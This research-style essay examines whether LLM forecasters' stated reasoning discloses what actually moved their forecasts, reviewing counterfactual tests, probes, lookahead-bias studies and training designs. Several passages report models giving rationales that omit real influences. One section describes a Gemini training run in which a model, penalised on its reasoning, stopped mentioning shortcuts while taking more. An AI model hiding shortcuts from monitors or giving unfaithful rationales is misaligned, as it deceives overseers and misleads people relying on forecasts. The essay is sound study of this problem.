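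## Does the reasoning disclose what moved the forecast?

Suppose the utility's prompt includes a heatwave warning that raises the forecast peak by 30 megawatts, but the rationale mentions only people coming home to cook. To detect the omission, a tester has to remove the warning and let the model write a new rationale and forecast, because editing the sentence about cooking would not reveal it. If the forecast falls, the warning influenced the original forecast, and the original rationale should have mentioned the warning.

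### Changing one input

| | The rationale cites the input | The rationale doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast moves without the input | Disclosed influence | Undisclosed influence |
| Forecast stays the same | False claim of influence | Nothing to disclose |

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a test of this kind for models that classify text. The test searches for words that change the model's answer when inserted into the input. If the model's explanation of the new answer contains none of the inserted words, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. In one example, inserting "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention that word.

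This gives the same weight to a word that shifts the model's probabilities just enough to change the answer as to one that shifts them a lot. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore measures how far each inserted word moves the probabilities, and correlates that with whether the explanation mentions the word. In an example about people riding in a carriage, inserting "joyous" moved the probabilities by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the explanation mentioned the word. Explanations score well only if they mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

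A rationale that lists every input will always mention the one that mattered. To account for this, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) asks for explanations of different lengths. It counts a false positive whenever an explanation mentions a word that had no effect, so an explanation that mentions everything scores no better than one that mentions nothing.

With a numerical forecast, a tester can also compare the size of the effect with the size that the rationale gives.

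### Removing and planting news articles

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) reports the most detailed test of a forecaster's disclosure, though it covers the probabilities of events, not time series. Researchers at the companies Goodfire and Eternis studied an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis had trained to forecast. A typical question is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have a first court hearing. Most prompts include five news articles, and the model writes its reasoning, an answer, and the probability that the answer is right.

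The researchers removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. The rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.215. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it does between runs of the same prompt.

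The measure of change in the reasoning is a crude average of two scores, one for shared words and one for shared character sequences. "Demand will rise tomorrow because of the heatwave" and the same sentence with "fall" make opposite predictions, but they share seven of their nine distinct words, a word overlap of 0.78. "The hot weather should push up consumption" makes much the same claim as the first sentence, but their word overlap is only 0.07. Some of the 107 cases may therefore contain a changed argument that the measure missed. The researchers also recorded whether the reasoning cited the removed article by name or title, which is closer to a test of disclosure, but the 23% figure isn't based on that record.

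Some of the 460 shifts may also be noise. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs, the difference between two averages of three would have a standard error of

0.07 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.057

and 38% of comparisons would show a shift above 0.05 by chance. The observed share was 35%. Where the forecast only moved by chance, the reasoning had nothing to disclose. Repeating the calculation with pairs of identical prompts would show how much of the 23% is due to this.

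The researchers then planted a false article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, in the prompts for 489 questions. Another copy of Claude judged whether the reasoning cited the article.

| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast moved, reasoning cited it | 81.2% |
| Forecast moved, reasoning didn't cite it | 2.5% |
| Forecast didn't move, reasoning cited it | 14.7% |
| Neither | 1.6% |

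The article counted as cited for a question if the model cited it in any of three runs. When runs are counted separately, the model did not cite the article in 3.8% of the runs where the article had changed the forecast.

The model thus mentioned the false articles very often, and they misled it very easily. The 2.5% and the 23% are not directly comparable, because a judge looked for mentions in one case and a formula measured overlap in the other. A real difference is still plausible, because a planted article introduces a striking new claim, which is easy to cite. A genuine article often repeats what the other four report, so removing it may lower the model's confidence without changing the argument. Much of a demand history is similarly repetitive.

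### Do the model's activations reveal the change?

The researchers also trained a probe on the model's activations to estimate whether its answer was correct. Across all 1,792 removals and plantings, the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in the stated probability and was in the right direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, it was in the right direction 78.5% of the time.

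*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes the probe as a lie detector, which is too strong. The probe estimates whether the answer is right, so a change in its output suggests that the model's confidence has changed. It doesn't identify the article responsible, and it can't distinguish an influence that was concealed from one that the text left out. If the probe read activations from the same runs that produced the stated probabilities, chance differences between runs could also have moved both the probe's output and those probabilities. The comparison with the correlation of 0.215 is also uneven, because that correlation covers only the removals.

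A probe could still help an auditor choose which forecasts to examine, such as those where an input shifts the probe's estimate but leaves the rationale unchanged.

### Knowledge of the outcome

A tester can't remove what a model learned in training, so the usual substitute is to tell the model to ignore it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions were resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest.

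The study used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the models could ignore what they knew, they should have scored about the same on both sets of questions, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores.

The reasoning gave little sign of this. When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, over 98% of their rationales made no explicit reference to later events. That share was slightly higher for models trained to reason at length than for the others (98.8% against 98.2%), but their gap in Brier score was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

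Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored about the same on both sets, at 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions weren't much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. But the two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

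This is good evidence that the models used information that they were told not to use and that their reasoning didn't mention. They may not have recalled the outcomes themselves, since a model trained on events up to a week before an election has an advantage even if its training data didn't include the result.

An average gap can't show which forecasts used the forbidden knowledge, and individual cases are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, though it cited a base rate of around 10% to 20%. The lower figure might reflect knowledge of the outcome or a sensible adjustment for that war. Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Its rationale stated that Turkey and Hungary had ratified the application, which broke the rule but disclosed what moved the forecast.

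### Recalling a famous series

When a language model forecasts a time series, it may already know the later values from its training data. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o a date and asked for that day's closing value of the S&P 500 stock index. Its average error was 0.61% for dates before its training data ended in October 2023, and 16.87% for later dates. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2010 did not make it less accurate for later quarters. Under that instruction, when asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after.

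A model that recalls the next values of a series can use them to forecast a rise, then write that "recent momentum points to a further rise." The forecast would agree with the rationale, and a reader might be able to reconstruct the forecast from the text, but the stated reason would not be what produced it.

Recall is harder to detect when the prompt contains recent values, as a forecasting prompt always does. Given the previous two days' closing values, GPT-4o had a low error both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because one day's close is usually near the next. Recall was easier to see in the direction of the change, which GPT-4o got right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after.

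*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes whether a model has memorized outcomes from whether that memorization affects its forecasts. A tester could ask the model for the value on each date without giving it any history, then check whether its ordinary forecasts are more accurate on the dates it recalls well.

Changing the date in the prompt is a more direct test. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead with an explanation. One prompt gave the real date, and the other gave the same figures but dated them February 2030. Both prompts told the model not to use knowledge from the three years before the real date or later. The researchers repeated this for 80 real dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. For all three models, the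 forecasts differed between the two prompts by more than chance would explain.

The case of November 2008 shows that a model's explanation can leave out what changed its forecast. Interest rates were at 1%, growth at 0.8% and inflation at 3.7%. Given the real date, the models made lower forecasts and usually read the figures as the start of a recession. DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued that weak growth was a bigger danger than inflation because interest rates were so low. With the same figures dated 2030, it treated inflation as the bigger danger, so the date had changed the forecast even though the model gave the interest rate as its reason.

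Other explanations did mention knowledge the test ruled out. In a less strict version, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3 explained a forecast dated August 2008 by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008.

A model might also react to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts across future dates only. The differences were mostly much smaller, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. Their prompts contained three numbers rather than a history, and they read only a sample of the explanations. The study is therefore stronger evidence that dates affect forecasts than of how often explanations omit this effect.

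### Four tests for a time series

These methods can also be applied to a language model that forecasts 24 hourly values. No published study appears to have applied them to a numerical series and scored whether the rationales disclose what moved the forecast.

**An irrelevant number.** People's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one, which psychologists call anchoring. Language models do something similar. To test a forecaster, one could add a sentence saying that a random number generator produced 400, and in another version 700. The anchoring index is

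(median forecast with the high number − median forecast with the low number) / (high number − low number)

If the forecast peaks are 575 and 590 megawatts, the index is 15/300, or 0.05. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) also presents the same numbers as coming from a reliable source. This is useful here because a forecaster should move towards an engineer's estimate of 700 and cite it, but should ignore a random 700.

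This test has to check more than whether the reasoning mentions the anchor, because a model can restate the 700 and still move its forecast towards it without disclosing that effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) had models restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring slightly on all five test items, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in that study, though other studies disagree about whether reasoning models resist it better. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate, so irregular series, where confidence is likely to be low, are a good place to test for anchoring.

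A tester can check whether a past spike affected a forecast by removing the spike. Suppose demand at 19:00 is usually 560 megawatts but reached 700 on one day of the past two weeks. The tester can replace the 700 with 560, rather than delete it, because deletion would shift every later value by an hour. A model that averaged the 14 past values for 19:00 would forecast 570 with the spike and 560 without it. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 megawatts, 50 forecasts from each version give a standard error of 3 megawatts for the difference between their averages, which is small enough to detect the change. The test is most informative when the stated reasoning includes ignoring the spike as an outlier. If replacing the spike still lowers the forecast, that part of the reasoning is false.

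A tester can check whether the year in the date labels affected the forecast by moving every date by 28 years. This keeps the month and the day of the week the same, at least between 1901 and 2099, so it preserves legitimate information about seasons and weekends, although holidays such as Easter will move. If the forecast changes and the rationale discusses only the shape of the curve, something about the year had an undisclosed effect. The tester can also multiply all the values by an arbitrary constant, which may stop the model from recognising a famous series while leaving the pattern intact.

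The tester can compare a forecast the model gives immediately with one it gives after reasoning, which shows how much of the forecast the model could produce without the text. The baseline prompts in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* can be used for this, because they differ only in whether they ask for reasoning first. Two immediate forecasts will also differ from each other by chance. If their average hourly difference is 8 megawatts, and the difference between an immediate forecast and a reasoned one is 9, the reasoning changed very little. With a reasoning model, the tester also has to switch off the hidden thinking for the immediate forecast.

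### Is the forecast settled before the reasoning starts?

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports this last test for event forecasts, using a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers started the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately. This answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of questions in the main set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets from another source. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

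The researchers conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before reasoning begins. This somewhat overstates the result for the answers, because a third of them changed, though the changes didn't make the model much more accurate. In a related check on questions where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer 4% of the time, kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time, and led to a different wrong answer the other 24%. A matching answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part, since a model can reach the same answer in two ways.

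How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations. On questions that mainly require recalling a fact, they could do this long before the text revealed the answer. On hard science questions that take several steps, the reasoning looked more genuine. Stopping the reasoning early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier set but only 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

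For time series, the evidence is about accuracy rather than early commitment. *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the REC4TS benchmark, which has eight datasets on subjects such as flu cases, traffic and employment. The paper compares immediate forecasts from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with four alternatives, at horizons of three and six months, with and without accompanying text, for a total of 96 comparisons per alternative.

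| Alternative to an immediate forecast | Lower error in |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 44 of 96 |
| Combining several reasoned forecasts | 62 of 96 |
| Having the model correct its forecast | 46 of 96 |
| Using the developer's reasoning model | 31 of 96 |

A single chain of thought hurt slightly more often than it helped, and the results in TFRBench were similarly mixed. It helped somewhat more often at six months (25 of 48) than at three (19 of 48), but the difference could easily be chance. Of the reasoning models, only DeepSeek-R1 beat its counterpart more often than not.

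Combining several forecasts was the one clear success, but the reasoning may have contributed little to it. Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit by taking the median of more samples from Chronos and Moirai, two time series foundation models that write no reasoning. This reduced the models' squared error by 20% to 50%.

These results compare only errors, so they can't show how often reasoning changed a forecast. It clearly did on agricultural data, where chain of thought raised GPT-4o's average squared error from 0.021 to 0.909. The standard deviation across the three runs was 1.275, so one of them probably went badly wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may use their reasoning better.

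Reasoning may matter more when the prompt describes an event whose effect the model has to work out. In TimeOmni-o1, where a language model steers a separate forecaster, reasoning lowered the average forecast error by about 6%. In the examples they examined, Zhang and colleagues found that the version without reasoning mainly followed sizes and times stated in the event description, while the full system worked out the shape of the effect. The error rose when they replaced the description with one from another sample, so the description affected the forecast, but they didn't measure whether the reasoning changed to match the new description.

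### A true account of a forecast settled early

Even if a model settles its forecast before it writes any reasoning, the rationale can still disclose what caused the forecast. Suppose the immediate and the reasoned forecast both peak at 19:00, and the rationale cites the evening peaks of the past two weeks. A tester moves all of those peaks to 17:00. Both forecasts now peak at 17:00, and the new rationale cites the 17:00 peaks. The rationale correctly identified why the forecast peaked when it did, even though the model didn't need to write it to place the peak. The history led to both the forecast and the explanation, which is the common cause structure Bao and colleagues describe.

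The explanation can also be wrong about what caused the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a tool such as a search engine, and could often read the decision from the model's activations before the reasoning began. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, it switched in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision, even though the researchers' intervention, and not the reasons the model gave, had caused the switch.

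An auditor therefore can't tell whether to believe the rationale by forcing an immediate forecast alone, but can by also changing the input. If removing the heatwave warning lowers both the immediate forecast and the reasoned one by 30 megawatts, the warning affects the forecast without the reasoning text. A rationale that attributes 30 megawatts to the heatwave is still correct, and if the weather service withdraws its warning, the planner can safely subtract those 30 megawatts.

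## Can a forecasting system be made to follow its stated reasoning?

A developer could try to build a system whose forecast has to follow from its stated reasoning. Code could compute the forecast from the text, the text could guide a separate forecaster, or training could reward a model for keeping its forecast consistent with its reasoning. In published systems of each kind, the forecast can still depart from the reasoning in some way.

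### Computing the numbers from stated parameters

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTS*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to turn a description of a time series into a program. The model writes a list of parameters, such as the start and end of each trend, the period, amplitude and phase of the cycle, the position and size of local events, and the noise level. It also writes a Python function that builds a series from these parameters. A computer runs the function, so the language model never writes the series itself.

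The series therefore always follows from the program, apart from any random noise. But it may not match every parameter the program lists. In the published template, the function's last step can rescale the series to a target standard deviation. If the parameters give a cosine an amplitude of 80 and the target standard deviation is 50, the rescaled cosine has an amplitude of 50 × √2, or about 71. The model also writes the function, and the required format doesn't ensure that the function uses every parameter. A developer who wants a firmer guarantee that the series matches the parameters could write the function once and let the model fill in only the parameters.

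Training began with 500 artificial examples in which the description, program and series all came from the same parameters. It continued on 6,300 real series with descriptions, using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A valid program that ran earned 15% of the maximum score, and the other 85% was for matching the real series in length, values, correlation and spread. No part of the score compared the parameters with the description.

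This works because each description comes from the series the model has to produce. In the evaluation, for example, software measures the target's trend, cycle, events and noise and puts them into a template, so a series close to the target will also fit the description. In forecasting, the description is the model's own prediction and may be wrong, so matching the outcome and matching the description are separate goals.

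On eight public datasets, the generated series had an average correlation of 0.68 with the targets. The best method trained on each dataset reached 0.23, and the best of three language models that wrote the values directly reached 0.06. When Yuan and colleagues reworded the descriptions but kept the same attributes, the results generally got worse. The program determines the series, but the wording still affects which program the model writes.

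CodeTS sees no history, so past values can affect its output only through the text. A forecaster of this kind would need the history to choose its parameters, and the history could then influence those parameters without passing through the stated reasoning. This would be simpler to test for, because one could edit a stated reason, such as people being home to cook, and check whether a single parameter changes, rather than 24 noisy values.

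### Using text to choose between forecasts

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* gives the language model less control. A time series foundation model uses the history to generate eight candidate continuations for the next stretch. The language model reads accompanying text, such as a notice that a plant will shut down, and decides whether the text is relevant to that stretch. If it is, the language model ranks the candidates. The foundation model extends a promising candidate to the end of the horizon, and the language model scores the complete forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text. The system does this 64 times, using earlier scores to decide where to search next.

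The language model can't write or change a forecast's values. If the text includes news of a factory closure but every candidate keeps demand at its normal level, the final forecast will too. When the system has to return a single forecast, its last step weakens the influence of the text further. It returns whichever of its five highest-rated forecasts is closest to the centre of all 64, so it may pick a more typical forecast over the one that fits the text best.

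The researchers tested the planner on Context is Key, a benchmark of 71 tasks in which the text contains information that the history lacks. The planner reduced the foundation models' error by only 1% to 6%. The researchers then added misleading sentences from other tasks to the text. The planner's error changed by about 2%, while the error of a language model rose by 20% when it wrote its forecast directly and by 29% when it reasoned first. Both the small gains and the small change occur because the text has little effect on the planner's forecast, whether it is helpful or misleading. The researchers treat the 2% as a strength, and it is one for accuracy.

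The text could help or hurt the two prompting methods more. With Qwen2.5-7B, direct forecasts had about 5% more error than the better foundation model, while forecasts made after reasoning had about 13% less, the best result on the benchmark. With the three other language models, reasoned forecasts were 27% to 134% worse than the foundation model. Misleading sentences had a larger effect on reasoned forecasts, so reasoning may make the forecasts depend more on the text, but comparing errors can't show which words changed them.

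### Blending forecasts that have different reasons

*NEXUS* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) combines three forecasts. The first, called the anchor, uses only the numerical history and comes from a foundation model or a custom program. For the "macro" forecast, a language model first states a shape, including the total movement and the turning points, and then writes numbers to fit it. For the "micro" forecast, it writes the numbers first and then justifies them. The macro and micro forecasts both use dated reports of events as well as the numerical history.

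Nexus gives each forecast a weight based on its past errors. For a single time step, ignoring correlations between steps, the blend is

ŷ = (4π/σ² + q₁/ω₁² + q₂/ω₂²) / (4/σ² + 1/ω₁² + 1/ω₂²)

where π is the anchor, q₁ the macro forecast and q₂ the micro forecast, and σ², ω₁² and ω₂² are the variances of their past errors. The 4 comes from a setting that treats the anchor's variance as a quarter of its measured size.

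Suppose the three forecasts have been equally accurate and have peaks of 540, 600 and 570 megawatts. The blend is (4 × 540 + 600 + 570) / 6, or 555. The macro rationale supports a peak of 600, but it accompanies a blended forecast that peaks at 555. If someone changed the stated peak to 630 and the macro numbers matched it exactly, the blend would rise by 5 megawatts, a response ratio of one sixth.

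Nexus returns the macro and micro explanations as its rationale. In this example, that rationale would leave out the forecast with two thirds of the weight. This would be easy to fix, because the blend is a formula. Anyone given the three forecasts and their weights could recompute the result and see how much each argument changed it.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 compared these rationales from Nexus with ones that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote under an ordinary prompt. Counting each tie as half a win, Sonnet preferred the Nexus rationales 71% of the time and Opus 74%. They judged domain relevance, event relevance, internal coherence and analytical depth, so a rationale could do well without being consistent with the blended numbers.

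### What training rewards

Two recent training methods, *STRIDE* and VeriTime, do not directly reward a match between text and numbers. *STRIDE* trains a small language model and a time series foundation model together. VeriTime (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*) trains language models to answer questions about time series.

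| System | Training signal | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Text loss | The rationale with a teacher model's rationale |
| STRIDE | Forecast loss | The forecast with the actual outcome |
| VeriTime | Process rewards | Steps of the reasoning with reference steps |
| VeriTime | Answer reward | The final answer with the correct answer |

STRIDE's teacher knows the outcome when it writes its rationales, and the small model learns to write similar ones from the history alone. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

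total loss = α × text loss + β × forecast loss

A rationale that resembles the teacher's and a forecast close to the outcome both reduce the loss, even if they contradict each other.

The foundation model in STRIDE receives the history and an average of the small model's internal activations. According to the paper's discussion, the small model produces these activations while reading the prompt, which includes a draft of the reasoning written by a larger model. The small model writes the final rationale in parallel with the forecast. The forecast can therefore depend on the draft, but not on the rationale that the user sees. Changing 19:00 to 17:00 in that rationale would not change the forecast.

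The paper nevertheless claims that the design enforces "strict alignment" between the narrative and the numbers. Its evidence is the consistency score from TFRBench's rubric, which measures only whether the two agree.

Matched reasoning improved STRIDE's accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On weekly solar data, the error (MASE) was 0.315 with matched reasoning and 0.985 with reasoning from other series. On a cloud-computing dataset, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.429 and 0.431. On monthly US births, the error was lower when a generic description of the series replaced the reasoning (0.525) than with the full system (0.627).

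VeriTime checks the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 writes solutions in six steps, and software keeps those with the right answer and extracts reference labels from them. During reinforcement learning, the model earns 5 points for a correct final answer. It can earn 2 more for naming relevant patterns in the data, 2 if its first concrete answer is right, 1 for understanding the task, and 1 if its answer is still right after it checks its work.

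These rewards made a 3-billion-parameter model more accurate, and removing the one for patterns lowered its accuracy by an average of 19%. But the model can get full marks without deriving its answer from the patterns. It needs only two correct patterns and isn't penalized for wrong ones, so it can safely list many within the length limit. The trained model identified the right patterns 65.2% of the time, which is below its final-answer accuracy in all three main tasks. It apparently got some answers right without identifying the correct pattern, although the matching may have missed patterns that it worded differently.

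VeriTime's questions are about anomalies, causes, calculations and classification. For a forecast, a similar reward could check the model's claims about the past, such as whether demand peaked at 19:00 on most days. This would encourage the model to describe the data correctly, but not to make a forecast that follows from its description.

Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier systems for rewarding mainly the final answer. If a forecaster is rewarded only for accuracy and takes its numbers straight from the history, it earns the same reward whatever rationale it writes, so training does not favour a true one.

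If the text does affect the numbers, training favours text that leads to accurate numbers, even if the text doesn't describe them correctly. For example, a model might write "19:00" whenever it puts the peak at midnight. If the series does peak at midnight, that text would help the model forecast accurately but mislead the planner about when to expect the peak.

### Rewarding agreement

An obvious remedy is to add agreement to the reward:

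reward = accuracy + λ × agreement

Here agreement could be the share of stated features that appear in the forecast, and λ sets how much agreement counts. A model that writes "peak at 19:00" above a forecast that peaks at noon can raise its agreement by moving the forecast's peak to 19:00 or by learning to write "peak at noon".

Changing the rationale to match the forecast will often be easier than changing the forecast to match the rationale. If the original forecast is the better one, changing it would reduce accuracy, but rewording the rationale would not. Writing the rationale first doesn't prevent this, because a model may already have largely settled on its forecast before it writes any reasoning. Training could therefore produce a rationale that describes the numbers perfectly but had no part in producing them.

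It could also produce vaguer rationales. Scoring coverage and subtracting the mismatched baseline would discourage this, but the model could still reach its forecast some other way and then write a rationale that describes it.

Training on edited rationales would instead aim to make the forecast depend on the stated reasoning. The developer would change the stated peak from 19:00 to 17:00, keep the history the same and reward the model for changing its forecast to match. TimeOmni-o1's training on annotated instructions may have had a similar effect. But the true peak is still at 19:00, so rewarding a forecast that matches the edited rationale conflicts with accuracy and could teach the model to follow a bad argument against good evidence.

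### When Google penalised the reasoning

Google has seen a model change its words in response to a reward that was meant to change its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

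During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that exposing the reasoning to the grading caused the decline in mentions.

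The 61% is a fall in the use of certain terms, but the number of shortcuts the model mentioned may have fallen much less. If shortcuts became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the 126, a fall of 10%. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

Unlike this penalty, which discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut, a reward for agreement doesn't discourage it from mentioning anything true about the forecast. If the reward changes only the text, the planner at least gets an accurate description of the numbers, but may not get the real reason for them. For example, a model that copied its peak from an operator's note could receive the full reward for writing "evening peak, because people will be cooking".

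In both cases, though, the model could satisfy the training signal by changing either its text or its behaviour, and in Google's run it changed its text but kept taking the shortcuts. We can't estimate from one small run how often this would happen with forecasts. The risk is probably greater for models that are good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both Nexus and STRIDE use, is unusually good at this.

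Developers could reduce the risk by applying the reward only to the forecast numbers. The model would then learn to write numbers that fit a given text, with no direct reward for rewriting the text. The text might still change, because the same network writes both. Developers could also score only a short rationale meant for the reader and leave the longer chain of thought out of the reward, which would keep some of the reasoning free of this pressure.

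### The cost in accuracy

Words leave out much of what a forecast contains. CodeTS's descriptions list the period, amplitude, phase, events and noise level, far more than most rationales do, but its average squared error was still 0.032 with each target scaled from 0 to 1. The typical miss was therefore √0.032, or about 18% of the range. For demand that runs from 420 to 580 megawatts, that would be about 29 megawatts. Some of this error is random noise that no description could capture, and some comes from mistakes in the programs.

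Nexus gives another estimate of how much accuracy is lost when a forecast has a single rationale. On hourly temperatures, the blend had an average error of 1.97°C, compared with 2.49°C for the best of its three components. Relying on one language model forecast would have raised the error by at least 26% on temperatures and at least 15% on electricity demand. Blending helps most when the forecasts make different mistakes, because these partly cancel out, so the blend gains accuracy by departing from each rationale.

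Scale is a particular weakness when a language model writes the forecast values, and a rationale that correctly predicts a rise is little help if those values are a thousand times too small. On Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs series with reports, *LLM as Forecasting Planner* found a few errors that were orders of magnitude too large. They came mainly from wrong units or scale rather than a wrong trend. In one domain, the values ran to hundreds of millions, but nothing in the text indicated this.

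Ignoring the text reduces accuracy more when the text contains decisive information. Das and colleagues also tested forecasters on 245 series that each came with a description of a coming shock. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the description, had an error of 0.068, compared with 0.193 for Chronos-2, which received only the history.

For a utility, it might be better to put only the effect of events into words. A foundation model would forecast ordinary demand from the history, the language model would state an adjustment, and code would add the two:

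y(t) = b(t) + s(t)

where b(t) is the baseline and s(t) the stated adjustment. If the baseline for 18:00 is 560 megawatts and the text says that the heatwave will add 30 between 16:00 and 20:00, the forecast for 18:00 is 590. If the weather service withdraws its warning, the planner knows exactly how much to subtract. The rationale would no longer have to account for the shape of the whole day, only for the 30. But if the past few days were already hot, the baseline may include some of the heat's effect, and the planner would be left with a forecast that is still too high after subtracting the 30.
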